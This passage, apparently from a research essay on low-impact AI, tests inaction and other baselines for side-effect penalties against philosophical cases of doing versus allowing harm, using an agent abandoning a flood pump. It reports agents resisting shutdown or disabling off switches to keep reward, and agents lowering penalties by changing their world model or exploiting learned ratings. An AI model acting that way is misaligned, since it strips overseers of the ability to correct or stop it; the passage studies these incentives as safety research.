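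The stepwise baseline gives the right result for that gate, but it penalizes the agent for switching off its own powered pump. This is a mistake if McMahan and Woollard are right about the pump. The test in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* is whether the harm would have happened if the agent had made no decision. The stepwise baseline makes almost the same comparison, and its penalties fit the test in all five cases, so a designer could say that it follows Persson and Savulescu instead. But they deny that causing harm is in itself harder to justify than letting it happen, so their view gives designers no reason to penalize one and not the other.

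The case where the agent took over the pumping is harder to judge. The stepwise baseline with forecasts penalizes the takeover, which McMahan also considers the harmful act. But he thinks the takeover does harm only if the flood comes, so until then the agent has a special reason to keep pumping, which the stepwise penalty doesn't give it. The initial inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to keep pumping, but it penalizes stopping, which isn't the harmful act on McMahan's account.

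Combining the two penalties would not solve the problem. The floodgate that the agent gave away and its own powered pump both score 0 on the initial inaction baseline and 1 on the stepwise baseline, so any formula that used only these two scores would treat them alike. McMahan and Woollard, however, give them opposite verdicts.

### When the comparison starts

Lindner and colleagues define both baselines using the same policy of always doing nothing. The baselines differ only in the state from which the agent follows this policy, so we can write both as

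s′ₜ = T∅ᵗ⁻ᵐ(sₘ)

Here m is the step from which we imagine the agent doing nothing. Setting m = 0 gives the initial inaction baseline, and m = t − 1 gives the stepwise one. Naiff and Goel also describe a future inaction baseline, which sets m to the present and compares later states.

When an agent withdraws aid, the penalty depends on whether the agent provided it before or after m. To score the philosophers' cases, suppose that the penalty is 1 if the victim dies in reality but survives in the baseline, and that the comparison extends far enough to include the death.

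| Case | Start before the agent's involvement | Start just before the withdrawal | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace | 0 | 0 | Allowing |
| Burning Building (enemy) | 1 | 1 | Doing |
| Burning Building (firefighter) | 0 | 1 | Allowing |
| Hospital | 0 | 1 | Allowing |
| Impoverished Village | 0 | 1 | Allowing |
| Gallows | 1 | 1 | Doing |

If the comparison starts before the firefighter acts, moving the net incurs no penalty, because without the firefighter there would have been no net and the person would have died anyway. If it starts once the net is up, moving the net incurs a penalty, because the net would have caught the person. The penalty similarly depends on whether the comparison starts before or after the doctor connects the first patient in Hospital, and before or after the client gives his accountant power of attorney in Impoverished Village. If the client had never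 done so, no money would have gone to the village. Once the accountant is about to sign, the villagers will live unless the client phones.

The early start reproduces the common verdict in all six cases. The late start gives the stepwise penalties. These match Quinn's account, which counts actively removing a barrier as doing harm in every case. The initial inaction baseline therefore looks better here than in the cellar case, but only because none of the six cases involves someone taking back aid he has finished giving. The firefighter's net has not caught anyone yet, and the respirator still uses the hospital's resources. In the Pipe Sealer case, the aid is finished. If nobody else would have mended the pipe, the early start gives the worker no penalty for removing his seal, although McMahan denies that the worker merely lets the victim die.

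No single rule for when to start the comparison works in every case. Suppose that on the same day the agent installs a floodgate in one cellar and gives it away, and sets up its own powered pump in another. A year later it opens the gate and switches off the pump. If the comparison starts before the installations, neither flood is penalized, and if it starts after them, both are. To penalize only the flood through the gate, designers would have to start the comparison after the installation in the first cellar but before it in the second. They would need a reason to treat giving the gate away as a new starting point, and the formula doesn't provide one.

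The starting time can also depend on what counts as the same agent. McMahan thinks a doctor who takes over a colleague's shift can let a patient die by disconnecting a machine that the colleague connected. Suppose an operator replaces an AI agent with a newer version, which then switches off a pump that the older version set up to prevent a flood. The new version is penalized if designers measure impact from its own first day, but not if they measure from the older version's first day. On McMahan's view, the new version merely allows the flood if it is acting in the same role as the older one.

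### What would have happened without the agent?

Philosophers have tried to define doing and allowing harm with comparisons similar to these baselines. Kagan's test, which asks whether the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed, resembles the initial inaction baseline, especially if designers imagine that nobody ever switched the AI on. Donagan's test, in which the agent exists but does not intervene at the relevant moment, resembles the stepwise baseline. Some counterexamples to these tests are also problems for the baselines.

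Kagan's example of the king who refuses to feed his brother is a problem for the initial inaction baseline only if that baseline is a world where the agent was never switched on. Suppose a town can afford either a flood wall or an AI agent, and it buys the agent, which then declines to pump out a flooded cellar. If the town had never had a working agent, it would have built the wall and the cellar would be dry, so the agent is penalized for a flood it merely allowed. If designers instead imagine the agent present but idle, the baseline has no wall either, and the agent gets no penalty. The town might still want to know that buying the agent left the cellar worse off, but the agent did not make that decision.

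*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* mentions another of Kagan's cases, in which a king stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking. She would have been worse off without him, so the test wrongly implies that he did not harm her. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem with people whom the agent has already helped. Suppose the agent installs a floodgate and, a year later, carelessly breaks the householder's shelves. Without the gate, water would already have ruined the shelves, so a measure that records only whether they are usable would show no loss. Woollard suggests asking whether the particular harm would have occurred without the agent. Without the king, there would have been no stab wound. Designers could apply the same test only if their measure distinguished broken shelves from waterlogged ones.

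### When somebody else would have done it

Howard-Snyder describes a case that is a problem for both baselines. An assassin, Sassan, kills Victor, but if he hadn't, his colleague Baxter would have shot Victor instead. Now suppose an agent opens a floodgate it found and floods a cellar, while a vandal is ready to open the gate at the same moment. The cellar would have flooded if the agent had never acted, and also if it had done nothing just then. The agent therefore gets no penalty under either baseline, although it clearly did the harm.

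According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett replied that we should ask about Victor's death at that particular time, since most of the other things Sassan could have done would have delayed it. Howard-Snyder answered that we can change the story so that Baxter would have killed Victor at the same moment. Timing affects the penalty in a similar way. If the vandal would have opened the gate one step later, the agent's penalty is 1 under the stepwise baseline without forecasts, but 0.01 if the baseline uses the discounted average of all later times, with γ = 0.99.

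Backups like Baxter may be common among AI agents, because an operator can run many copies of the same agent. When two copies are each ready to open the gate if the other doesn't, neither gets a penalty for the flood. Kamm thinks the right baseline is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene, but makes an exception for harms with more than one sufficient cause.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests keeping the counterfactual tests but applying them to the agent's behaviour instead of the harm. If Sassan had not existed, it would not be true that Sassan pulled the trigger, so pulling it counts as an action. Quinn's account can then classify the death. But used this way, the tests only distinguish action from inaction, so they cannot show that the firefighter allows harm by moving his net.

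### Keeping still

Bennett's own method depends on whether few or most of the movements open to a person would lead to the result. Because infinitely many movements are possible, *Negation and Abstention* gives equal weight to equally specific descriptions of movement.

Quinn tested Bennett's method with two cases about a man called Henry. In one, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, unless Henry moves. In the other, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion. Intuitively, Henry allows Bill to die if he keeps still in the first case, and kills him if he waves an arm in the second. The method gives the opposite answers, because keeping still is only one of many things Henry could do.

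Bennett replied that keeping still usually makes no difference to the outcome, which may be why we assume it always counts as allowing. He asked us to imagine that Henry can barely keep still, and sweats and strains to do so because he wants the result. Bennett thought this would feel like making the result happen.

Both baselines handle Quinn's cases, because they compare what the agent did with doing nothing, however many other options it had. A robot in Henry's place would get no penalty for keeping still while the dust settled, and a penalty of 1 for setting off the motion detector. But if the environment has no suitable no-op, a designer might compare the agent's action with a random one, which would give much the same wrong answers as Bennett's method.

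Other cases show that doing nothing is not always innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bennett's example of someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by staying where he is. He seems to do harm, but a robot in his position would incur no penalty for staying still under the stepwise baseline, or under the initial inaction baseline if it was already sitting there when the comparison started.

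In Bennett's counterexample to Donagan's test, a muscle spasm would jerk Henry's hand onto an alarm button unless he controlled it. If he controls it, the test implies that he keeps the alarm silent, although he seems merely to refrain from setting it off. Similarly, a robot's arm might drop onto the lever of a floodgate when the robot loses power. Since a no-op amounts to switching the robot off, the robot incurs no stepwise penalty for letting its arm drop and flood the cellar.

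Howard-Snyder gives a different counterexample to Donagan's test in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A man sleeping on a hillside wakes to find a rock rolling towards him, and stays where he is because it would otherwise kill some children further down. Donagan's test seems to imply that he merely allows the rock to stop, since his body would have stopped it if he had stayed asleep. A robot that stayed put would incur no penalty, which seems harmless. If it moved aside, it would incur a stepwise penalty for the children's deaths, whereas Woollard counts ducking out of a missile's way as merely allowing harm. The powered pump raises the same problem, because in both cases the agent withdraws protection that depends on something of its own.

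### Ownership, permission and promises

The baseline formulas use only the state of the world and how it changes when the agent does nothing, so who owns a barrier does not affect the penalty. If the agent had lent the householder the floodgate instead of giving it away, Woollard would say that opening it merely allowed the flood. The penalties would still be 0 with the initial inaction baseline and 1 with the stepwise one.

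Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty for taking a net depends on who put it up, so the baseline can seem to take account of ownership when the owner put it up. When a man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, he incurs no penalty for taking the net he put up himself, but does incur one for taking a stranger's net. But if the stranger had borrowed the man's net and put it up, the man would incur a penalty for taking back his own property.

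Permission doesn't change the penalty either. If the householder asks the agent to open a floodgate it found shut, to put out a fire in the cellar, the agent incurs the same penalty for the flood as if he had begged it to leave the gate shut.

Finally, suppose the agent promises to work its hand pump until December but stops in June. On McMahan's account, it still only allows the flood, but the promise may make stopping wrong. Neither baseline penalizes stopping. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives the zero penalty for not acting as a reason for using the stepwise baseline, but the penalty is also zero when not acting breaks a promise.

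### Does the mismatch matter?

In 2020, Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, asked Krakovna whether an impact measure should also evaluate the baseline, since the baseline outcome is sometimes good and sometimes as bad as a pedestrian's death. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen would usually require people to provide information about each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

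Shimi answered that killing someone by inaction felt different from not killing someone by inaction. Krakovna agreed that impact measures ignore such judgments. She thought his intuition came partly from the word "killing", which suggests responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain without it.

This reply is partly convincing. A penalty is not meant to be a moral verdict, and designers can use the task reward to give an agent other reasons to continue a service. Avoiding the word "killing" also seems to help when the agent lets go of a pump it took up on its own initiative, since McMahan agrees that it merely allows the flood. But the question remains when the agent has taken over from someone else. In that case, the cellar would have stayed dry if the agent had never come, and it floods because the agent lets go. We can say this without morally loaded words, and the stepwise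 baseline still gives no penalty for letting go.

The baselines can also filter out effects that the agent caused. When the agent opens the floodgate before the vandal can, it causes the flood, but the comparison leaves the flood out of the agent's impact.

Bennett's criticism of counterfactual tests applies to Krakovna's comparison between doing nothing and never being deployed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it a mistake to treat harm you could have prevented like harm that happens when you do not exist. Only the first is a consequence of your conduct, because you chose not to prevent it. An agent holding the pump handle can choose whether the cellar floods, unlike an agent that was never deployed.

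"What happens by default" is also ambiguous when an agent is already helping. The causal definition of harm in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires us to choose a default action or policy before asking whether an action was harmful, much as we have to choose a comparison treatment to measure a drug's effect.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. In its example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but if the default is that he does not have them, Batman has not harmed him. The paper gives no general method for choosing the default, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default in a case of euthanasia. They could also disagree about the default if Robin had been using Batman's clubs for a year and Batman took them back.

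Krakovna's reply works well for the customer's sushi, because the customer would get it whether the agent had never acted or did nothing just now. But when an agent stops helping, these two baselines can give different results. To choose between them, designers have to decide whether the default includes the help already given. That means deciding what people may expect to keep, which takes the kind of human judgment that impact measures were meant to avoid.

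## Can a baseline charge an agent for abandoning a service?

An agent that lets go of its own hand pump receives no penalty under either inaction baseline. If it took the pump over from a person after measurement began, it is penalized under the initial inaction baseline but not under the stepwise one. To penalize abandoning a service more reliably, designers need a baseline other than inaction. They may not want to penalize every case, though. McMahan thinks an agent merely allows the flood when it drops a pump it chose to operate, whereas dropping a pump it took over can turn the takeover into an act that does harm.

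### Comparing with how things were

Designers could use the cellar's starting state as the baseline, so that the penalty depends on how wet the cellar was when measurement began. An agent that pumps out an unprotected cellar that has already flooded, and later stops, gets no penalty, while an agent that takes over from a person who was keeping the cellar dry, and then stops, gets a penalty of 1. This fits McMahan's view, but only because of when measurement began. If the designers begin measuring a day later, when the agent is already pumping, the cellar starts out dry in both cases and stopping always brings a penalty of 1.

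The penalty could also compare each new state with the one just before it, so that s′ₜ₊₁ = sₜ. The cellar was dry just before the agent let go, so the penalty is 1 and the agent scores −0.8 with either pump. Pumping leaves the state unchanged, so it incurs no penalty, even under a symmetric measure. Under that measure, the stepwise inaction baseline would give a penalty of 1 for every stroke.

However, this comparison ignores why something changed. If the householder floods his own cellar to put out a fire, an agent that could have stopped him gets a penalty of 1 for leaving him alone. Comparing with the starting state has the same fault, so it led agents to take the customer's sushi. Naiff and Goel set that baseline aside because it gives an agent a reason to force the world back to its starting state.

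Both comparisons can also make an agent resist being switched off. Switching off a running agent removes nearly all its ability to pursue goals, which attainable utility counts as a large impact. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the agent disabled its off switch when its baseline was the starting state. If the agent is working a hand pump, switching it off also floods the cellar, so even a measure based only on the water favours an agent that stays on.

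### A safe policy in place of doing nothing

Lindner and colleagues suggest that where doing nothing is dangerous, experts could write a policy known to be safe and use it as the baseline. For the cellar, that policy might be to keep pumping. The agent then gets a penalty of 1 for letting go, with either pump, and no penalty for pumping. The agent would also have to be careful with the householder's papers, because they stay dry and clean in the new baseline.

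Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such a policy can take a lot of time and is not always feasible. An engineer could write one for a hand pump in a line, but a safe default for a car has to steer, brake and give way. The designers would therefore need a policy that could drive competently before they could measure the impact of the one they were training.

Even the one-line policy involves a moral judgment, because it treats an agent that volunteered like one that sent somebody else away. To penalize only the second, the experts would have to specify that an agent must keep pumping if it replaced someone who would have carried on. The agent would then need a record of how it came to be pumping. They might prefer a default of pumping until the householder has had a week to find another pump. The baseline would then penalize an agent that left without warning but not one that gave a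 week's notice. This is close to the duty of notice that Woollard thought the client might owe the villagers who had lived on his money for a year.

A default of carrying on can also hide harm that the service does. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard describes a car taking an injured passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If the car stops, the passenger dies, and if it drives on, it kills the pedestrian. Woollard thinks it should stop. But if the baseline is a car that always completes its journey, the pedestrian dies in the baseline too, so running him over adds no penalty, while stopping adds a penalty of 1 for the passenger. If the default is to brake for anyone in the road, driving on adds a penalty of 1 and stopping adds none. The experts who write the policy therefore have to decide when an agent should give up a service as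 well as when it should continue.

### Forecasting what the agent will really do

Lindner and colleagues also suggest changing the forecasts that designers add to the stepwise baseline. Designers would forecast what the agent would do under its current policy, rather than assume that it does nothing after its latest action, but would still use inaction for the baseline.

Suppose again that the designers give the agent a reward of 2 for relieving the person at the pump, count only losses, and compare the two forecasts at a single later time. If the agent's policy is to keep pumping, the cellar is dry in both forecasts and the takeover brings no penalty, so its total is 2. If its policy is to leave before the time of the comparison, the forecast includes a flood that the person would have prevented. The agent then receives a penalty of 1 at the takeover and gains 0.2 when it leaves, for a total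 of 1.2, so it now has a reason to stay. An agent that took up a pump of its own accord can still leave without penalty, because the cellar would have flooded without it. Both results fit McMahan's account, including his view that the takeover is the harmful act and does harm only if the flood comes.

But the method penalizes a departure only if the agent's policy already includes it. If further training changes the policy after the takeover, or if the agent leaves after the period the forecast covers, abandoning the service again carries no penalty. The method can also penalize the same plan many times. An agent that plans to open a floodgate next week receives a penalty at every step from which the forecast extends that far, because the gate stays shut in the baseline. The method also doesn't help with the agent's own powered pump, since switching it off still carries a penalty of 1.

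### Comparing with what people expected

A baseline could instead describe what people expected the agent to do. This works well for traffic. Under the stepwise baseline, an ordinary driver has a huge impact just by staying awake, because the alternative is a car with nobody steering. Other people expect drivers to drive normally, so under the expectation baseline normal driving has almost no impact and falling asleep at the wheel has a large one.

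In the cellar example, the penalty would depend on how much the householder relies on the pumping. On the first day he may have no idea whether a volunteer will return, so the penalty for stopping is small. After a year of dry floors he expects the pumping to continue, and the penalty is close to 1. An agent that took over from a person would be penalized for stopping even on the first day, because that person left expecting the agent to carry on.

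A baseline built on what people expected is still counterfactual, because designers have to work out how the world would have gone if the expectation had come true. They also have to find out what people expected, and people may not have a definite expectation. For example, someone can be surprised that the pump stopped and also feel that they should have seen it coming.

A more serious problem for services is that people expect little of an unreliable helper. If an agent had often abandoned pumps, nobody would be surprised when it abandoned another, so it would receive almost no penalty. To avoid this, the baseline would have to reflect what the householder was entitled to expect, which a survey of his predictions could not establish.

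People may also expect different things. The householder might count on the pump all winter while the operator regards it as a trial that ends in November. Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule for such disagreements: count an act as impactful if anyone finds it impactful. If d_A and d_B are two people's measures of impact, the agent uses max(d_A, d_B). This protects the householder, but it would also let one person's unreasonable expectation keep the agent running the pump indefinitely. Naiff and Goel think a model might learn from people's ratings what they count as impact, much as chatbots learn from human feedback, but they warn that it might learn to exploit mistakes in what the ratings taught it.

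### Paying for the result the service maintains

Krakovna and her colleagues proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline, which lets an agent undo its own effects, and changing the task reward so that the agent receives it in every state where the task is complete. An agent rewarded for each step that the vase is off the belt has no reason to put it back.

Suppose the designers give the agent a reward of r for each step that the cellar is dry. With its own hand pump and a loss-only measure, an agent looking one step ahead gets r by pumping and 0.2 by stopping, so it keeps pumping if r is more than 0.2. With a symmetric measure, r has to be more than 1.2, because it must also outweigh the penalty for keeping the cellar dry. In both cases, the agent's whole incentive to continue comes from the reward. If the agent instead took over from a person after the start, stopping already scores −0.8,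 so even a tiny r is enough.

Lindner and colleagues object that states after the task is complete can have bad side effects, and that a reward large enough to prevent the agent from undoing its work may make it ignore them. An agent given a large reward for a dry cellar might pump the water into the neighbour's. They also object that some tasks have no completed state and give reward gradually. This matters less for the cellar than for looking after a sick person, because each dry hour is easy to recognise. Their third objection is that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is the most damaging objection here, because the agent would lose its reward even if the householder wanted to replace it with a better pump.

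Where rewards are rare, designers could instead restart the initial inaction baseline each time the agent receives one. If the agent is rewarded for installing a floodgate, the new baseline begins with the gate in place, so opening it later incurs a penalty of 1. Designers can therefore treat a completed gift as a new starting point. If they reward the agent for handing over the gate but not for setting up its own powered pump, the agent is penalized for opening the gate but not for switching off the pump, as McMahan's account requires.

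The same rule fails for the pump that the agent took over from a person. If the agent receives a reward for relieving that person, the new baseline begins after the person has gone home. Nobody is pumping in that baseline, so the cellar floods there too, and the agent receives no penalty for letting go. Without the restart, the penalty would have been 1. For the pump that the agent took up by itself, the penalty is zero with or without the restart.

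A proposal by Lindner and colleagues has a similar limit. It uses a causal graph of the environment to find the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent may not interfere with those consequences but may undo everything else. This works for a floodgate, because installing the gate is a goal and the dry cellar is a consequence of reaching it. Pumping has no such goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks of that kind as an open problem.

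### Rewarding the agent for what remains possible

Krakovna and colleagues also tried a reward for remaining able to carry out other tasks later:

r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach that state from s, and 0 if it never can. D(s) is 1 at the end of an episode and 1 − γ before that.

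Suppose the cellar is either dry or flooded, a flood does permanent damage, and the agent can cause one in a single step. If the two future tasks are equally likely, γ is 0.99, and β and D are left out, a dry cellar is worth (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995 and a flooded one is worth (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Letting go of either pump therefore lowers the value by 0.495. But this version of the reward led agents to take the sushi.

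To prevent that, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy since the start. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from keeping open a task that would have become impossible by default. If that policy is to do nothing, the two pumps come apart:

| Pump | Second agent's cellar | Value of staying dry | Value of flooding | Cost of letting go |
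|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | Flooded | 0.495 | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| Taken over after the start | Dry | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.5 |

The agent does very slightly better by dropping its own pump and much worse by dropping the one it took over. Relative reachability gives the same incentives with the initial inaction baseline.

Designers can choose a baseline policy other than inaction. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, an agent that receives only this reward can never do better than by following the baseline policy. If designers chose continued pumping as the baseline, this reward alone would never favour stopping. However, the proof holds for any baseline policy, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice to others.

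### Harm compared with a default

Two definitions of harm from 2022 make the choice of default explicit. *Counterfactual harm* measures how much worse off a person is than he would have been if the agent had taken a default action ā:

h = E[max(0, U(ā, Y*) − U(a, Y))]

Here U is the person's utility, a is what the agent did, Y is the actual outcome, and Y* is the outcome the default action would have produced. The agent maximises U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. Like a loss-only impact penalty, h counts only what someone loses.

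The paper illustrates the measure with two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four in five patients survive under either treatment. With no treatment as the default, the first does no harm, but the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived untreated.

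The default can also be an action the agent has a duty to take. If a customer has paid for golf clubs and the clerk keeps them, the default is to hand them over, so the clerk harms him. A doctor who fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require also does harm, while a bystander with no duty of care does not. For the cellar, designers could make stopping the default for an agent that volunteered and pumping the default for one that took over. With a utility of 1 for a dry cellar and 0 for a flooded one, h is 0 if the first agent stops pumping and 1 if the second does. These are the scores McMahan's account suggests, but only because the designers have already decided which agent had to keep pumping.

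The same paper's approach can also handle the vandal who would have opened the floodgate if the agent had not. In its example, Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have. To find the harm Alice did directly, we compare her theft with a world in which she leaves Bob alone and Eve also does nothing. If two copies of an agent were each ready to abandon a pump if the other stayed, this comparison would stop either from escaping blame on the grounds that the other would have abandoned it anyway. Someone still has to decide when to hold the others' behaviour fixed. In another example, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. Here the paper takes into account what Eve would otherwise have done, and finds no harm.

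*A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it leaves him below that level and causes this outcome in place of a better one. In a variant of the paper's example about Batman's golf clubs, Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season. If Batman now keeps the clubs, he plausibly harms Robin. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

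The caddy is much like the householder whose volunteer has pumped for a year. If a dry cellar has become the householder's default, the volunteer harms him by stopping. But the default is set for the householder, so it applies to everyone who could have kept the water out. A second robot that walks past the abandoned pump also leaves him below the default, and it also causes the flood in the paper's broad sense of cause, which includes failures to act. A designer who charged for harm defined this way would charge the passer-by as well as the agent that left.

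*Counterfactual harm* raises a related objection. An officer sees his soldier drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and the other will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. Under the rival definition, the officer harms him, because we may hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire and conclude that a rescue would have worked. But the soldier would have died either way. The objection is good, because it would be strange to penalize an agent for abandoning a service that could not have helped.

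In reply, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took it, so the harm is zero. An agent whose default was to keep pumping would likewise score zero harm if its pumping brought down a wall. *Counterfactual harm* would change the default to no treatment when assessing what the drug did. A designer who wanted to charge an agent for both abandonment and damage would therefore need a different default for each.

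Whether the harm is strict also depends on the agent's options. Suppose the agent drops the pump to put out a fire that would have destroyed the house. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* would count this as harming the householder, but not "strictly", because staying at the pump would have been worse. If the agent could have called him to take the handle while it fought the fire, it harms him strictly. The paper's example is a car that swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer gave the car only two options, but Bob says the car could have alerted him.

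### Who decides what a machine owes?

Naiff and Goel suggested in 2023 that ChatGPT is in effect taking a no-op when it says it is not designed for a certain conversation. Treating refusal as the default makes sense for a new request. But if a model has been managing someone's medication reminders for months, refusing to continue withdraws help the person was already receiving.

Naiff and Goel thought low-impact AI still faced many problems, starting with how to define it. They found little research on what happens to a penalty when the agent's model of the world changes, and warned that an agent could lower its penalty by changing that model. For example, an agent that took over a pump would be penalized less if it came to believe that the person was about to leave anyway. Newer work, such as the altruism agent of 2025, still starts from the older baselines.

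Philosophy may not supply the missing default either. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that how we should apply the distinction between doing and allowing harm to driverless cars depends on how we understand their behaviour, what kinds of car people build, and what the law and the public expect of those who put them on the road. She compares them with ordinary cars. If one skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, we say the driver does harm, although she has not moved. We treat the car as an extension of her body, and Woollard thinks this may be partly a convention.

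Nobody has quite that relation to a driverless car. We might adopt a convention that its owner or maker counts as doing whatever the car does, or we might treat the car itself as an agent, even if it is not really one. Woollard thinks the constraint against doing harm really applies once such a practice exists. She adds that some conventions would be better than others, because their practical consequences differ and some would stretch our idea of an agent too far.

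A convention could settle some of the cellar cases. Regulators might allow an agent to take over a service from a person only if it hands the service back before it stops. If people came to take this rule for granted, an agent that took over a pump and stopped without handing it back would do harm on Woollard's account, as Foot's actor does by staying away from the theatre. Designers could then write the rule into the baseline, so that the baseline has the agent pumping until someone else takes over.
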